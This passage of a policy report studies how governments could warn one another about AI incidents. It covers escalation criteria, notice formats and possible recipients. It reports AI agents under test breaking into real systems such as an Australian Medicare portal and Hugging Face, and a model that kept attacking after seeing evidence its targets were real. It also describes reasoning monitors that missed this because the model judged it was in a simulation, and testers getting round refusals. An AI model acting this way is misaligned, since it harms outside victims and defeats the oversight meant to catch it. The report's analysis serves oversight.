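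The deadlines probably did not apply. Nobody was injured, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The closest category in California's law covers models that deceive their developer. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to hide their cheating from automated graders, but it saw little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers, so it is arguable whether that category applies. The European code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches fits the facts better, but it is doubtful whether the code covers tests of unreleased models outside Europe. Companies may also have filed confidential reports in California.

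Australia had no reporting law for AI developers. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the intrusion broke no existing law, and the police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that a government review in November recommended that Australia "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" and protect developers who report near misses. The government accepted all 18 recommendations and plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

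A deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened Australia's 84-day delay by at most 30 days, because OpenAI took the other 54 to notice the intrusion. For Anthropic's April incident, it could have shortened the delay by only three days. Anthropic found that incident within two days of starting to look, so the records existed and searching them was feasible. Requiring developers to search their test logs regularly would probably lead to earlier warnings than shortening the deadlines would.

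### Did voluntary disclosure work?

OpenAI identified itself as the source of the Hugging Face intrusion a day after making the connection. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying that he saw no malicious intent. OpenAI's announcement prompted a search by Anthropic, through which at least two organisations learned of intrusions they might never have noticed. Anthropic later published a fourth case and corrected its account of the first three, though no regulator had asked it to. OpenAI also introduced a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour and disclosed six more incidents.

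But most of this began because one victim, Hugging Face, had good monitoring and was willing to publish. OpenAI did not know what had happened until after Hugging Face had contained the attack, according to Reuters sources cited in ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The Hugging Face case led to both OpenAI's discovery of the Medicare intrusion and Anthropic's review. If Hugging Face had been less alert, the other cases might have stayed hidden for much longer. Australia's own systems never detected the Medicare intrusion, and Albanese's government called OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate".

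The failures matter more for a warning regime, because other governments need to hear about an intrusion while they can still respond. The companies did fairly well at publishing thorough accounts months later, which help engineers prevent the next intrusion. But those accounts came too late to help the Australian government in June, when it could not have known whether the intruder was an AI agent under test or a foreign intelligence service.

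### Engineering failures or a wider danger?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, argues that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks. He did not sign an October letter in which hundreds of scientists called for an international registry of serious incidents.

Some of the evidence supports him. A configuration mistake had left Anthropic's tests connected to the internet, and the companies had switched off safeguards they use in their products. When OpenAI later repeated its test with ChatGPT's usual setup, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who did sign the letter, also considers the incidents so far relatively minor and thinks better isolation could have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion. He still worries that an attack on important infrastructure could be serious,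 according to UA.News' *350 scientists call for international AI safety body*.

Anthropic first took a view close to LeCun's, describing its incidents in July as closer to operational failures because the models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. In September, after rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs that the targets were real, it withdrew that description and called the behaviour misaligned. The model had mostly carried on in the reruns, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic found no sign that the models had coordinated with one another, pursued goals beyond their task or tried to hide what they had done.

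Poor isolation explains how the agents could reach outsiders, but not why some of them kept attacking despite good evidence that the targets were real. LeCun is right that none of this proves an existential danger, but the victims needed a prompt warning either way.

The behaviour could also make future incidents harder to find. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. The monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the situation as a simulation. Developers increasingly rely on AI to search logs too long for people to read, so a model that misjudges its situation may also mislead the system meant to report it.

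## Which incidents should be reported abroad, and what should the report say?

A government that learns of an AI incident has to decide whether other countries need to know. If it tells no one, another country may face the same AI agent unprepared, but if governments reported every chatbot mistake, few people would read the notices. Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, there was no consensus definition of an AI incident for governments to start from. Gomez and colleagues designed their escalation criteria for deciding which incidents to report abroad.

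### Eight criteria and three outcomes

Assessors using the criteria reach one of three results. They escalate an incident that needs a coordinated international response, and issue an alert when other countries need only information or help. They discard the rest, although the developer or its own government may still have work to do. The questions come in this order:

1. Cause: did an AI system help to cause the incident? A confident no ends the process, but assessors keep a doubtful case open while they look for more evidence.
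2. Scope: do the rules exclude this field, as many laws exclude military uses? The framework itself proposes no exclusions.
3. Immediate danger: has a model given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone taken a dangerous model's weights, with no confirmation that they are contained? Does the developer lack a confirmed ability to correct the system or shut it down? One yes means escalate.
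4. Pattern: does the incident share a root cause with another recent one? If so, assessors add up the harm and judge the incidents together.
5. Harm: has harm occurred in any of ten categories, such as physical injury, financial loss or privacy? If it has reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) in a single category, escalate.
6. Spread: has harm occurred in two or more countries? Is it still spreading across borders, so that stopping it requires action abroad? Either means escalate. If it is spreading but needs no action abroad, escalate when the harm is irreversible and otherwise issue an alert.
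7. Permanent damage: has a contained incident done irreversible harm with consequences in other countries? If so, escalate.
8. Near miss: did the world narrowly avoid harm at level 4 or 5, through a failure that could affect other developers or countries? If so, issue an alert. If not, discard.

For the seventh criterion, Gomez and colleagues define D as the share of the damage that nobody can undo, from 0 (full recovery) to 1 (no recovery). Assessors estimate D separately for stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring the technology and restoring the society around it. If someone has poisoned a model's training data, for example, the developer can block the source in a day but may have to retrain the model. Since nobody knows D at first, assessors use the highest value that the evidence allows and lower it later. This is sensible because officials who wrongly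 treat an incident as reversible may lose their only chance to contain it.

The criteria work badly when an agent run from one country harms a victim in another and then stops. The imagined Danish intrusion would qualify for escalation while it was under way, since stopping it would take action in Singapore. But the Medicare intrusion was over long before OpenAI noticed it, and the known harm was small and confined to Australia. It would probably lead to an alert at most, and only if assessors thought a similar intrusion could have been severe. Asking whether the system acted from another country would close this gap. If it did, the victim's government should get a notice, whether or not anyone else needs to respond.

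### One incident, step by step

In January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. They found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which work like passwords for software. Anyone with those tokens could have impersonated other people's agents, some of which had permission to handle money. Moltbook secured the database within hours of hearing from Wiz.

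At the first step, Gomez and colleagues had only low to medium confidence that AI was a cause, because this was arguably an ordinary data leak at a company that happened to host agents. They kept the case open. No exclusion applied at the second step, and at the third they found no weapon, stolen weights or loss of control. They also found no earlier incident with the same cause. At the fifth step, they rated the harm to privacy and finances at only level 2 or 3. At the sixth and seventh, they found no continuing spread and no permanent damage with effects abroad.

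The remaining question was whether the incident counted as a near miss. If a criminal had found the database first, the harm could have reached level 4 or 5, and other agent platforms might have the same weakness, so the incident warranted an alert. If thieves had used the tokens to move money, it would have been escalated at the fifth step. The assessors could not rule out that someone had entered the database before Wiz, because only Moltbook had the access logs.

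### The stress test

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked hackers use Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure | Escalate | Severe harm in several countries |
| Users of xAI's Grok make sexualised images of real people, including children | Escalate | Combined harm, spread across at least 12 countries |
| Moltbook exposes its database | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate | Combined harm across many users |
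| A coding agent publishes an attack on a software maintainer who rejected its work | Alert | Could become severe if many agents did it |
| Indian police disrupt an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison | Discard | No confirmed AI involvement |
| Israel's military reportedly uses AI to select targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn police about a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard | AI was not a cause |
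| Russian military intelligence runs an influence campaign with generative AI | Escalate | Combined severe harm |
| A linked Russian network plants disinformation for AI models to train on | Escalate | Severe harm that is hard to reverse |

Five of the ten incidents led to escalation, two to an alert and three to a discard. The assessors discarded the military case, although they considered it the most severe of the ten and the framework proposes no exclusions. They explain that the framework defers to exclusions in existing law, and suggest a separate route for referring such cases elsewhere. A warning regime between rivals needs that route because military accidents are the incidents another government is most likely to misread.

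Ten cases are too few to show how often the criteria would give a wrong answer. Gomez and colleagues also chose the cases, partly to probe difficult areas, and scored them themselves. They had no outside panel to compare their answers with, unlike the researchers who tested health officials on Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations.

Their written accounts also disagree. In one, the Grok images qualified because their combined harm was severe. In another, that harm is only level 3, below the threshold, and the images qualified because they spread across borders. Under the flowchart, any severe incident is escalated, but a shorter description also requires cross-border spread. A fatal failure confined to one hospital would therefore be escalated under one version and possibly not under the other. These mistakes are fixable in a first attempt, but officials working at night with incomplete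 information will make more of them. A better test would be to give the same incidents to officials in several countries and compare their answers.

### Four faults in existing rules

The comparison with existing law is more convincing than the scoring. Gomez and colleagues identify four faults in the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 that would cause governments to miss incidents.

The paper recommends escalating before harm is confirmed when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its result. It cites a school shooting as an example. OpenAI had closed the shooter's account over violent activity but did not tell the police because the case fell short of its internal threshold for a credible and imminent risk. However, the paper's own criteria exclude this case at the first step because the AI system might have detected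 the danger but did not cause it. A government could still need such a warning if the user lived abroad.

Both laws also judge incidents one at a time. Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak. Each image might score only 2 or 3 for severity, so a regulator who assessed them separately would never escalate any of them.

Under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a bank must treat several smaller computer failures as one major incident if they share an apparent root cause, happen within six months and together meet the criteria for a major incident. The rule requires both the shared cause and the six-month period, although Gomez and colleagues describe them as alternatives. Suppose the same payment software fails three times in five months, and each failure affects 40,000 clients and costs €40,000. No single failure crosses the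 thresholds of 100,000 clients and €100,000, but the total of 120,000 clients and €120,000 crosses both.

For AI, the proposed time limits are shorter and depend on what the incidents have in common:

- About 30 days if they share a technical component, such as a model or a training dataset.
- About 60 days if they share a context, such as companion chatbots or the same group of users.
- About 90 days if different models independently show the same behaviour, because such patterns take longer to notice.

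OpenAI's agents probed Data USA on 28 May 2026, entered the Medicare portal on 18 June and reached Hugging Face on 11 July. The gaps were 21 and 23 days, so assessors would have grouped these events under even the shortest limit if they had traced them to the same testing system. But nobody had reported the first two when the third began. Late discoveries can also prevent related incidents from being grouped, as Gomez and colleagues found with the Russian campaign. Their framework should allow assessors to reopen an expired period when new evidence links older incidents, which it currently does not.

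Gomez and Machado (2026) note in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that intelligence agencies and journalists uncovered state influence campaigns that had produced no signal in any developer's systems. Governments therefore need a way to add their own findings to the companies' reports.

A third fault is setting thresholds that nobody can measure. The EU counts an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" as a serious incident. To apply this, a developer would have to list the obligations, decide what breaches each one and find signs of a breach in its own data. California's numerical thresholds for casualties and property damage are much easier to check, but they leave out, for example, a breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users. DORA falls between the two, with moderate numerical thresholds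 for how many clients a failure affects, how long it lasts, how much it costs and how many countries it reaches.

Finally, both laws treat continuing harms as single events. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people at the time, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The problem has no start date and affects many countries every week, so a warning triggered by its existence alone would never end.

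Banks have a similar problem with fraud, which never falls to zero, so their regulators step in when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. An AI regulator could likewise require a report when, say, a rate that is normally 7 users in 10,000 stays above 9 for a month. Companies would first have to measure the same thing, which they don't do now. Anthropic tracks "disempowerment potential", which only partly overlaps with OpenAI's categories. A regular exchange of statistics probably suits such slow changes better than an urgent warning.

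### A narrower trigger

In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes that American law use a trigger that covers only extreme threats. Ortega groups frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research as "security-critical" sectors, in which the worst accidents could kill thousands of people within months.

Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not threaten national security. Any later event that weakens a claim in the argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. For example, if a developer had claimed that its model could not help a non-expert intercept communications on critical infrastructure, and then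 found the model helping a non-expert do this at an electricity substation, it would have to report the incident even if the power supply was not interrupted.

Written claims make reporting faster because the company does much of the thinking in advance. Under the OECD's definition of a hazard, staff have to judge whether an event "could plausibly" lead to serious harm. Ortega imagines an on-call team that discovers a plan to use its system against a water treatment plant, while nobody on duty knows anything about water systems. A written claim would give that team something definite to check.

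The proposal also gives companies a reason to claim as little as possible. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that the agency review each case and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The proposal doesn't specify how strong the evidence against a claim must be. More seriously, it covers only publicly released models, so it would have missed most of the 2026 intrusions, which happened during training or tests. Ortega notes that developers could write similar cases for internal use, and the 2026 intrusions are a strong reason to require them.

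The two proposals could work in sequence. A developer would use a trigger like Ortega's to decide what to tell its own government, and that government would then use criteria like those of Gomez and colleagues to decide what to tell other governments.

### What belongs in the message

Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, propose a standard reporting form. They built it from 12 databases and documents on AI harms, and from reporting systems in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. The form covers:

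- whether harm occurred or nearly occurred, what type it was and what contributed to it;
- seven severity factors, including how many people were exposed, for how long and whether anyone can put things right;
- documents describing the model, the wider system and the training data;
- the system's purpose, the sector, the dates, the location, the existing safeguards and the people involved;
- the response, and an assessment of the ethical impact.

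Missile launch notices and first notices under the 1986 nuclear accident convention are much shorter, giving little more than what happened, when and where. American accident rules, which Ortega reviews, are similar. An airline must immediately report the nature of an accident, the aircraft's position and any known damage. A nuclear plant has between one and 24 hours to report, depending on severity, and must then keep reporting whether its protective measures are working.

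The form by Dixon and Frase suits a database, where researchers want to compare thousands of incidents, but it works less well as an urgent warning. It identifies the person reporting but not an office that can be reached at any hour, and a recipient would have to guess from a missing end date that the incident was still going on. It also includes an ethical assessment, which nobody needs in the first hour. Dixon and Frase accept that some facts will emerge only later, so the same form could be used for the final report.

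An urgent notice should say what happened, whether it is continuing, whether anyone intended it, and whom to call. Gomez and colleagues leave intent out of their criteria because officials rarely know it early and can escalate without it. That is right for deciding when to escalate, but the recipient has to choose between a police inquiry and a military alert, so the notice should address intent, even if only to say that it is unknown. It should also state whether any government was running the system.

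The sender can provide the model's version, the logs, the cause and the remedy after the first warning. A sender that waits for these details will warn too late, as OpenAI did with the Medicare intrusion.

The notice should leave out model weights and working exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), because no recipient needs them. A health ministry needs to know which disease to look for, but not how someone could make it more dangerous. Until a flaw is fixed, the sender should describe it only to the owner of the affected system and the maker of the software, over a separate secure channel. Other recipients can block the attacker's addresses without knowing how the attack works.

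### An invented notice in three stages

These messages continue the Danish example. The American government sends them to Denmark and Singapore, and marks uncertain statements with labels adapted from the AI Incident Database: "known", "likely" or "unclear".

**First notice, 3 March, 11:30 UTC, five hours after the developer found the intrusion**

- What happened: an AI agent run by a developer in California entered a Danish shipping company's network (known), starting at about 02:00 UTC today (likely).
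- Is it continuing? The developer cut the agent off from its model at 08:15 (known). Programs it left on two rented servers in Singapore may still be running (unclear).
- Was it intended? The agent was taking part in a test, and no US government body was running it (known). The developer has found no instruction to attack a real company (likely), but has not ruled out an outside attacker.
- Who else is at risk? The agent scanned two Danish ports (known) but does not seem to have entered them (likely).
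- What to do now: Denmark should block the attached addresses and keep its logs. Singapore should isolate the two servers without wiping them.
- Whom to call: the duty officer, at any hour, on the attached number. The developer's lead engineer is on the same line.
- Next message: within 24 hours, even if nothing has changed.

**Update, 6 March**

- Correction: the agent first entered on 1 March. Denmark should check its logs from that date.
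- Status: Singapore isolated both servers on 3 March, and the agent has shown no activity since (known).
- Intent: the logs show that the agent's task was to break into a mock company, and that it attacked a real one with a similar name (known). They show no outside attacker (likely).
- Damage: the agent copied about 12,000 cargo records (known) and changed none (likely).
- Evidence: the model's version, its tools and permissions, and the relevant logs are attached for investigators.
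- Open flaw: the developer has sent details to the shipping company and the maker of its remote-access software, which is working on a fix.
- New recipient: the agent also scanned a Swedish port, so Sweden is receiving this update and the first notice.

**Final report, 2 May**

- Cause: a configuration error connected the test to the internet, and the agent continued after seeing evidence that its target was real.
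- Missed warning: a monitor flagged the traffic on 1 March, but nobody read the alert until 3 March.
- Remedy: the developer now blocks outside connections by default and reviews such alerts within an hour. The software maker released a fix on 20 March.
- Wider risk: three other developers use the same testing software and have received the details.
- Still unknown: whether anyone else copied the cargo records while they were on the rented servers.

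The first notice gives the wrong start date and omits the cause, but it lets Singapore isolate the servers the same day. Governments should therefore agree not to hold prompt corrections against the sender. The statement about intent is only an assertion on 3 March, but by 6 March Danish investigators have logs they can compare with their own.

### How a capability warning would differ

A capability warning has no victim and often no event to describe, so it consists mostly of evidence about what a model could do. The closest precedent is the American executive order of 2023. Besides red-team results, it required developers to report on their training activities and on who owned and held a model's weights, according to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024). It also set a much lower compute threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on genetic sequence data.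 A foreign government would need some further information, as in this invented warning:

- Ability: the model took full control of a simulated hospital network in 14 of 20 attempts. The developer's previous model succeeded in 3 of 20.
- Confidence: with so few attempts, the true success rates could be anywhere from 48% to 86% for the new model and from 5% to 36% for the old one (95% confidence intervals). The improvement is clear, but a real hospital with staff on watch may be harder to attack.
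- Method: the developer ran the test with safeguards off, standard hacking tools and a limit of 50 hours per attempt. A government institute repeated part of it and got similar results.
- Access: about 400 employees use the model, and its weights are in two American data centres.
- Safeguards: the model refuses most requests for attacks, but testers got round this in six hours.
- Release: selected security companies will get access from 1 June, and the public no earlier than 1 September.
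- Spread: a downloadable model could match this ability in six to 12 months (low confidence).
- What to do now: hospitals should update their remote-access software and test their backups before 1 June.
- Review: the sender will confirm, revise or withdraw this warning by 1 May.

The warning lists safeguards separately from the model's abilities because someone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards. Without test results in OpenAI's public warning about Astra, other governments could not judge how large the jump in ability was or which defences to check first.

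Release plans show defenders how long they have to prepare, but they are also commercial secrets. One compromise would be for developers to give the earliest month of release without naming the day, much as the missile agreements let a state give only a rough area for a submarine launch.

A capability warning has a review date because it has no natural end, whereas an incident notice closes with the final report and a launch notice lapses after four days. Without one, a warning could stay in force long after hospitals had fixed their software or the developer had retired the model, and officials who receive many outdated warnings will start to ignore new ones.

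## Who should receive the warnings?

OpenAI sent its warning about the Medicare portal to the right government, but to an inbox that staff checked once a day. Nobody had agreed which office should get such a message. Governments could send AI warnings to a rival government, a clearing house that passes reports to people who can build defences, the network of AI security institutes, or an international body. A good recipient would react quickly, have the sender's trust, understand the technical details, reach every country at risk and keep secrets. No candidate meets all these criteria, and those that reach the most countries are the worst at keeping secrets.

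### The channel between Washington and Beijing

A warning to a rival matters most when the rival might mistake an accident for an attack. American and Chinese officials held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023 in Woodside, California, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). President Xi Jinping seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel. But when delegations met in Switzerland the next year, the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The two governments agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but the incoming Trump administration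 showed little interest in continuing the talks.

In May 2026, alarm about Claude Mythos in Washington and Beijing led officials to revive the idea of an emergency channel, though a senior American official said its form was still undecided. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed for the channel in talks with Chinese officials on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that American officials announced plans for an incident line before the two presidents met.

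The two governments published their results on 25 and 26 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are almost identical. Both announce a dialogue on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents, but neither defines an incident. The White House promised the next meeting "by November 2026" and China "in November 2026". The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, but the Chinese statement kept "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump told journalists the agreement did not extend to sharing technology: "I'm not looking to open it up".

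Bessent gave a fuller account in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the channel was working yet.

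Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed not to start any major military operation without a human involved. That would be a useful rule, but it appears in none of the written statements from the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump announced "joint guardrails" the next day but gave no details.

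The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN. It is not clear from public reports whether the meeting took place. More than two months after the Washington summit, there is no public evidence that the promised channel exists yet.

UDN adds that officials were preparing the dialogue within the two countries' economic and trade talks, and that Bessent led the September round with the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. Using the trade talks may have helped, because those officials were already meeting regularly, but it also exposes the channel to trade disputes. China has suspended military contacts over unrelated disputes before, and could do the same with an AI channel.

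### What the two governments have not defined

The public statements do not specify what would trigger a warning, the contact points, what the warning must contain or when it is due. They also mention only incidents, so a sudden jump in a model's abilities, like the one that revived the talks in May, would not clearly require a message. Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That discussion would be a natural place to add a trigger based on a model's abilities.

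Specialists disagree even about which incidents would count. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger is an autonomous agent getting unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, if it crossed from one country to the other, would clearly count under Triolo's version but might not under Chan's. Triolo's seems better for avoiding a misunderstanding, because a government that finds a foreign AI agent in its network has to guess the motive long before it can assess the damage.

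A short undated memo, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, offers an answer on all four points.

| | What the governments have published | What the memo proposes |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | "AI incidents" or "SI incidents", undefined | Death or serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or a serious breach or disruption of critical infrastructure for over an hour |
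| **Contact points** | None named | Existing secure national contact points |
| **Contents** | Nothing | A description of the model, the nature of the failure, whether it is contained, its impact and the follow-up |
| **Deadline** | None | 48 hours from the incident |

The memo's loss threshold and reporting deadline need revision. Criminals using AI for fraud could easily cause a loss of $200,000, so the line might fill up with police matters, while near misses do not count. The deadline runs from the incident rather than its discovery, so by the time OpenAI learned of the incident in Australia, it would already have missed the deadline by more than seven weeks. The memo also wants a joint working group of developers from both countries to review the reports, which would show each company's failures to its competitors. The memo predicts that reporting will work best if it is voluntary, confidential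 and free of penalties, which is probably right for a first agreement between these two governments.

Bessent has spoken of each side warning the other about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). That leaves open who would report the incident if a criminal in a third country used a downloaded Chinese open-weight model to attack an American port.

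### Would either government have anything to send?

In a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, policy researchers Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin argue that the negotiators have skipped a step, because neither government's companies give it the information it would need to send. American companies have no federal duty to report. A presidential task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is developing ways for companies to report breaches and hacks, but it is not a regulator.

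China has more power over its companies, but Lee and Hedlin find that its oversight is split among the cyberspace regulator, the industry and science ministries, the main economic planning agency and others. Some of these agencies lack technical staff, and many of the best specialists work at private research institutes, which have no authority to demand a company's latest model or its internal logs. The government has sent officials to Chinese laboratories to discuss possible limits on releasing the most advanced models. Lee and Hedlin want it to go further and name the teams that will test models before release.

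Triolo agrees that both countries need domestic reporting systems first, and only then a threshold for notifying each other. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows, but that talking could still help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

The criticism is also a little too strong. Companies have disclosed many incidents without a legal duty, and Chinese network operators already have to report serious cyber incidents within hours. Governments can also use a channel to ask questions. If Beijing asked about an agent in a Chinese power company's network, American officials would have a strong reason to call the developer the same day. But someone in Beijing would have to detect the agent first, and Australia's systems and two of Anthropic's victims failed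 to detect theirs.

### A clearing house for dangerous capabilities

Software companies have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A researcher who finds a security flaw tells the software's maker privately, and publishes it only after the maker has had time to fix it. O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed a version for AI models. A dual-use capability, in their sense, is one that seriously threatens security or public safety, such as finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, though defenders may be able to use it too. A report would pass through three groups:

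- **Finders** discover the capability. They include company staff, government testers and independent researchers.
- **A coordinator** inside the US government collects the reports, sorts them and passes on the important ones.
- **Defenders** act on them. They include government agencies, AI companies and other private firms, with one lead agency for each kind of risk.

The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the capability becomes public. In one of the paper's two invented scenarios, a developer finds before release that its model is good at cyberattacks and works with the government to use that skill to protect critical infrastructure.

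*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), a shorter version of the plan, puts the cost at $8 million a year. Fifteen staff would handle between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, most of them from five to ten companies. That is between 7 and 67 reports per person. The staffing looks adequate at the lower end and thin at the upper end if each report needs a technical check.

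Kraprayoon and colleagues wanted to put the coordinator in the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, because it already received developers' reports under the 2023 executive order. They also considered the US AI Safety Institute, whose parent agency is not a regulator and might worry companies less. The choice also matters abroad. The possible responses to a report include tighter export controls against foreign adversaries, so China would have good reason to see the clearing house as part of its competition with the United States. The clearing house could supply facts for a message to Beijing, but a different office should send the message.

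Most of this plan has not been carried out. It relied on mandatory reports, which ended with the executive order. Kraprayoon and colleagues had anticipated that and suggested contracts under which companies would report voluntarily, with limits on how agencies could use the information. They also suggested an independent coordinator at a research organisation such as MITRE. The October guidance on control incidents now asks companies to report to two federal agencies, and the Super Intelligence Force is working on reporting, but no American agency has publicly taken on the coordinator's whole job.

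The closest thing to a real trial was Anthropic's early release of Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which resembled the invented scenario. But Anthropic was both finder and coordinator, and it chose which defenders got access. A company can do that quickly and knows its own model best, but it has less reason to consider a water utility in a country where it has no customers.

### The network of AI security institutes

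The institutes have the people best able to interpret a capability warning. Their international network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a member. The network, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, compares testing methods and runs joint tests. It cannot require companies to hand over models or members to share their results with each other.

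Its members also have very unequal budgets. Lee and Hedlin report that the main American testing body has $15 million a year, about a sixth of the British institute's budget of almost $90 million. Yet the American body has far more to test, since American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers released one.

That ally's access depends on Washington. On 11 October 2026 the Trump administration lifted a block that had stopped American laboratories from giving the British institute early access to their models, according to bdnews24 (2026). It is unclear when the block began, and therefore whether it explains why the institute got no early look at Mythos 5.1 in September. Britain lost early access to new models for a time because of an American decision, even though it has the strongest institute and close ties to the United States, so Kenya or Singapore could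 hardly expect better treatment.

The institutes are therefore good recipients for detailed test results in ordinary times. Making them the only recipients is risky, because a government that wants to keep a new capability to itself can tell its companies not to share.

### An international body

Two days after the United States lifted the block, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter calling for an international body on containment and incidents. They want it to set standards for isolating models that can carry out cyberattacks and to keep a registry of significant security incidents, which would eventually become public. They argue that voluntary commitments by companies are not enough. A few days earlier, Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, had said that the EU's AI Act was sufficient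 to deal with rogue AI systems. The Act may be sufficient inside the EU, but it does not give EU officials the right to be told if a test in California causes an incident in Canberra.

A registry would help researchers find patterns and show which developers keep having the same accident, but it would rarely work as a warning because most entries would arrive after the danger had passed. The body running the registry could also send urgent notices if it had staff on duty at night, but the letter, as bdnews24 describes it, does not ask for such staff.

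Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, has proposed an organisation that would set standards for governments, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno's summary of his essay in *Foreign Affairs*. His model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. The FATF judges whether governments regulate their banks properly, but does not inspect the banks itself. It lists countries whose governments fall short, and banks elsewhere then stop doing business with those countries. About 200 jurisdictions now apply its standards.

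Trager's organisation would work in a similar way:

1. Leaders create it with a declaration at a summit, which could take months where a treaty would take years.
2. It publishes standards, including safety evaluations by third parties and strict oversight of AI systems that develop their successors with little human involvement.
3. Members write the standards into national law.
4. Members refuse AI products from countries that fall short, and stop selling them essential supplies such as Dutch lithography machines or Japanese chip materials.
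5. Companies that rent out computing power look for violations on their own systems and report them, as banks do.

China and the United States hold more than four fifths of the world's computing power for AI, so Trager would give each a permanent seat in a core group that decides by consensus. He thinks the organisation would be worth having even without them, because Chinese and American companies need markets and supplies in other countries. He accepts that the organisation could not stop a secret state programme unless governments also tracked chips and inspected sites.

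The most valuable part of the FATF model for warnings is the pressure it puts on governments to pass reporting laws, which would directly address Lee and Hedlin's criticism. A similar AI body would be a poor place to send an urgent message. Banks report suspicious payments to a national financial intelligence unit, not to the FATF, and those units exchange information through a separate network, the Egmont Group. An AI standards body would need a similar partner. Decision-making by consensus is another weakness, since a country with a permanent seat could presumably prevent its own listing.

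The United Nations could reach the most countries. Its General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance in August 2025, but the panel writes periodic assessments and the dialogue is a meeting. A more practical starting point is the directory of contact points for cyber incidents that the UN opened in May 2024, for which more than 100 states have named an office. The UN could extend the directory to AI incidents without creating a new institution, although the listed offices might not answer.

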